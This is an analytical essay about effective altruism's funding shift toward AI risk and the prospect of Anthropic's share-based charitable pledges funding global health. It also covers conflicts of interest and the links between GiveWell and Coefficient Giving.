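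One of Elizabeth Scharpf's complaints is about credit. She says early EA evaluators repackaged findings from randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes for tech donors. Duflo and Banerjee helped found J-PAL, a centre for such trials, in 2003, four years before GiveWell started. Her history is right, but a donor can accept all of it and still fund AI work. Her more serious complaint is that promises of charity are being used to excuse the danger of AI. Anthropic spent more than 90 pages of its stock market filing warning investors about risks that included catastrophe for humanity. Unlike the usual criticism of the shift, this complaint assumes the danger is real.

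### When a motive should lower trust

A forecaster who profits from a forecast may still be right, but outsiders should give the forecast less weight as evidence.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that your roof is unsafe. An independent inspector would warn you 80% of the time if it were unsafe and 20% of the time if it were sound, so a warning should raise your estimate to about 31%. A roofer who hopes to be paid for the repair might warn you 90% of the time if it were unsafe and 60% of the time if it were sound, so the same warning should raise your estimate to only about 14%. But if the roofer shows you a cracked beam, the roofer's interest in being paid hardly matters, because you can see the damage yourself.

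Forecasts about AI can be treated the same way. Insiders' private impressions that AGI is close should be discounted, and 80,000 Hours relied partly on such impressions when it narrowed its work. Published test scores and revenue figures should be discounted less, because people with nothing to gain can check them. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters expect AGI later than the insiders do, but they also think there is a real chance of it within 15 years. Critics would still have to explain that forecast even if they could prove that every Anthropic employee was greedy.

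Amodei and Olah couldn't have been protecting Anthropic shares when they advised Karnofsky, because the company didn't exist yet. According to Longterm Wiki, Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy, which is a reason to worry about friends reinforcing one another's views. By the time of the 2023 cut to GiveWell's funding, however, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna owned a stake in Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), they moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025, when it was worth an estimated $500 million. After that, they no longer stood to profit from it personally. It is also hard to see how moving money from bed nets to safety research would have made the stake more valuable.

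Coefficient Giving's conflict of interest policy bars staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. A subtler conflict remains. The organisation expects its future budget, and those of other donors, to depend partly on the value of AI companies, so it has a reason to avoid supporting campaigns that would hurt those companies, such as one to pause AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money for this reason. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports her accusation without evidence for or against it, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

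The conflict could get worse once Anthropic's staff can donate their shares. Anthropic wants outside bodies with no financial interest in the company to review its safety claims, but Karnofsky has pointed out that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review them. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and says it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. Several other safety groups have published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Donors should give more weight to findings from groups that turn down money from AI companies and their staff, at least where the work can't be checked.

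### The reply from AI wealth

People around EA took AI seriously early, and some of them founded or invested in AI companies. Defenders of the shift can argue that those companies may now pay for more global health work than the movement could have afforded otherwise. Peter Singer told the Associated Press that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

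Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest pledge, each promising 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The table shows how much the value of the pledge has changed within a year.

| Date in 2026 | Share price or valuation used | Value of the pledge |
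|---|---|---|
| February | Company valued at $380 billion | $38 billion |
| October 26 | Latest private share price | $79 billion |
| November 18 | Offer price of $83 | $112 billion |
| November 23 | Closing price of $87.64 | $118 billion |
| December 4 | About 45% above the offer price | $163 billion |

Fortune reported in December that the shares fell below the offer price within a week of the sale before climbing to the price in the last row.

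There are two sources of money besides the founders' pledge. About half of Anthropic's staff are in a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they promise to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, to which the company would add another $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion in late November.

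Nobody knows how much of this will go to global health, and the founders haven't named recipients. Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, which is the clearest sign that at least one founder cares about global health. Her brother has written mostly about the danger of wealth becoming too concentrated. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and its only example of such a group is workers who lose out because of AI. Transformer expects much of the employees' money to go to AI safety groups and political campaigns, though employees who give through GiveWell would be paying for bed nets and vaccines.

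### What has arrived so far

The gifts Anthropic has already announced have little to do with global health. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. A $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation covers health in poor countries, but Anthropic is contributing technology and engineers' time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

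Health charities have gained mainly from the expectation of AI money. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations comes from Good Ventures, whose fortune began with Facebook. Coefficient Giving is spending it early because it expects other donors to follow. GiveWell had already committed over $400 million in grants by July 2026, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. So the AI boom has probably already saved lives by leading Coefficient Giving to spend sooner, whether or not the other donors follow.

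Other charities are preparing too. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to buy many more phones for people without one. Its chief executive told Pollard that he felt "cautious optimism" but couldn't foresee the future.

### How good a defence the windfall is

Whether Open Philanthropy's decision to move money towards AI risk was reasonable depends on the reasons it gave. A later windfall for health charities was not one of them, so the size of that windfall doesn't affect whether the decision was reasonable.

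The windfall also didn't come from the money that global health lost. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, two years before the cut, and the money withheld from GiveWell's programmes went to other grants rather than shares. Defenders have a better case about the earlier years. Open Philanthropy's funding since 2015 helped to build the community from which Anthropic drew some of its founders and staff, and the movement's ideas about giving probably explain why so many of them have pledged their shares. But Amodei and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were already discussing which charities did the most good when they were doctoral students, so they might have become rich and generous even if no funder had cut a health grant.

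The pledged money may also reach charities late or not at all. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late 2027 for many of theirs. Donors can also put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them tax relief at once but sets no date by which a charity must receive the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". The philosopher Leif Wenar, one of EA's harshest critics, nevertheless told Transformer that he mostly trusts Anthropic's employees to keep their word.

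FTX is the obvious warning for charities that expect gifts from AI wealth. It invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its administrators later sold the shares to repay customers (Fortune, 2025). Charities that had counted on Bankman-Fried's promises lost that funding. Anthropic is a business with real customers, so a fall in its share price would shrink future gifts but wouldn't force charities to return past ones.

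Coefficient Giving describes the money it expects as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health and wellbeing. The examples below apply this formula to the founders' pledge, using invented percentages.

| Value of the pledged shares | Given within five years | Share to global health | Money for health per year |
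|---|---|---|---|
| $56 billion | 10% | 10% | $112 million |
| $112 billion | 20% | 10% | $450 million |
| $112 billion | 50% | 25% | $2.8 billion |

The 2023 cut reduced funding for GiveWell's recommendations by at most $250 million a year. The founders' giving would replace less than half of that in the first case and more than all of it in the second. The total loss of $750 million is less than 1% of the pledge at the offer price, so even modest giving would cover it, but the money would come too late for the children who went without nets.

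The reply based on AI wealth has a further weakness if AI is as dangerous as many EA donors believe. Suppose the founders gave their entire $112 billion to global health and saved a life for every $5,000. That would save about 22 million people, or 0.28% of everyone alive. If creating Anthropic had raised the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.28 percentage points, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved. The founders would say that Anthropic makes such a catastrophe less likely, which would be a far bigger benefit than the donations. Either way, Anthropic's effect on the risk matters more than its founders' donations, and nobody has measured that effect.

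### One industry and two organisations

Critics can also argue that if AI wealth pays for bed nets, a crash in AI shares could end that funding. In 2022, falling share prices reduced Open Philanthropy's planned support for GiveWell. Net campaigns are especially exposed because many are only just above the funding bar. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023, and it increased its grants accordingly. In its July announcement, it warned that it could become "a far more substantial or far less substantial funder" of GiveWell's recommendations.

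GiveWell has long relied on many smaller donors, who gave it $516 million in its 2025 reporting year. If they gave the same amount again, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would make up about two-thirds of the combined total, up from about a sixth in 2025. Some of those smaller donors also work in technology, so their gifts may fall at the same time as Coefficient Giving's.

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are closely linked. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, is one of four people on Coefficient Giving's Board of Managers. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have also helped pay GiveWell's running costs, up to a limit of 20%. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025, records that the heads of two large GiveWell grantees, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Evidence Action, sit on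 the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Daniela Amodei takes no part in the GiveWell board's decisions about either grantee.

In a letter published by GiveWell (2019), a departing board member objected to a plan to shrink the board to five people, including two co-founders and GiveWell's main funder. The board member called this a "tightening of control" at a time when GiveWell needed to be more accountable to the public.

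Open Philanthropy cut GiveWell's allocation by more than two-thirds in 2023 despite their shared directors, so the overlap didn't protect health programmes and doesn't seem to guarantee favours. Shared error is probably the greater risk, because GiveWell's estimates guide both its own donors and Coefficient Giving's largest health commitment. A mistake in them could misdirect well over a billion dollars.

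Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself. In September 2026 it offered between $10 million and more than $50 million each to new or growing funds that would tackle a particular health problem and raise money from other donors. More funds would bring more independent judgement about what to support, but the money would be no steadier if most of the new donors also hold AI shares.
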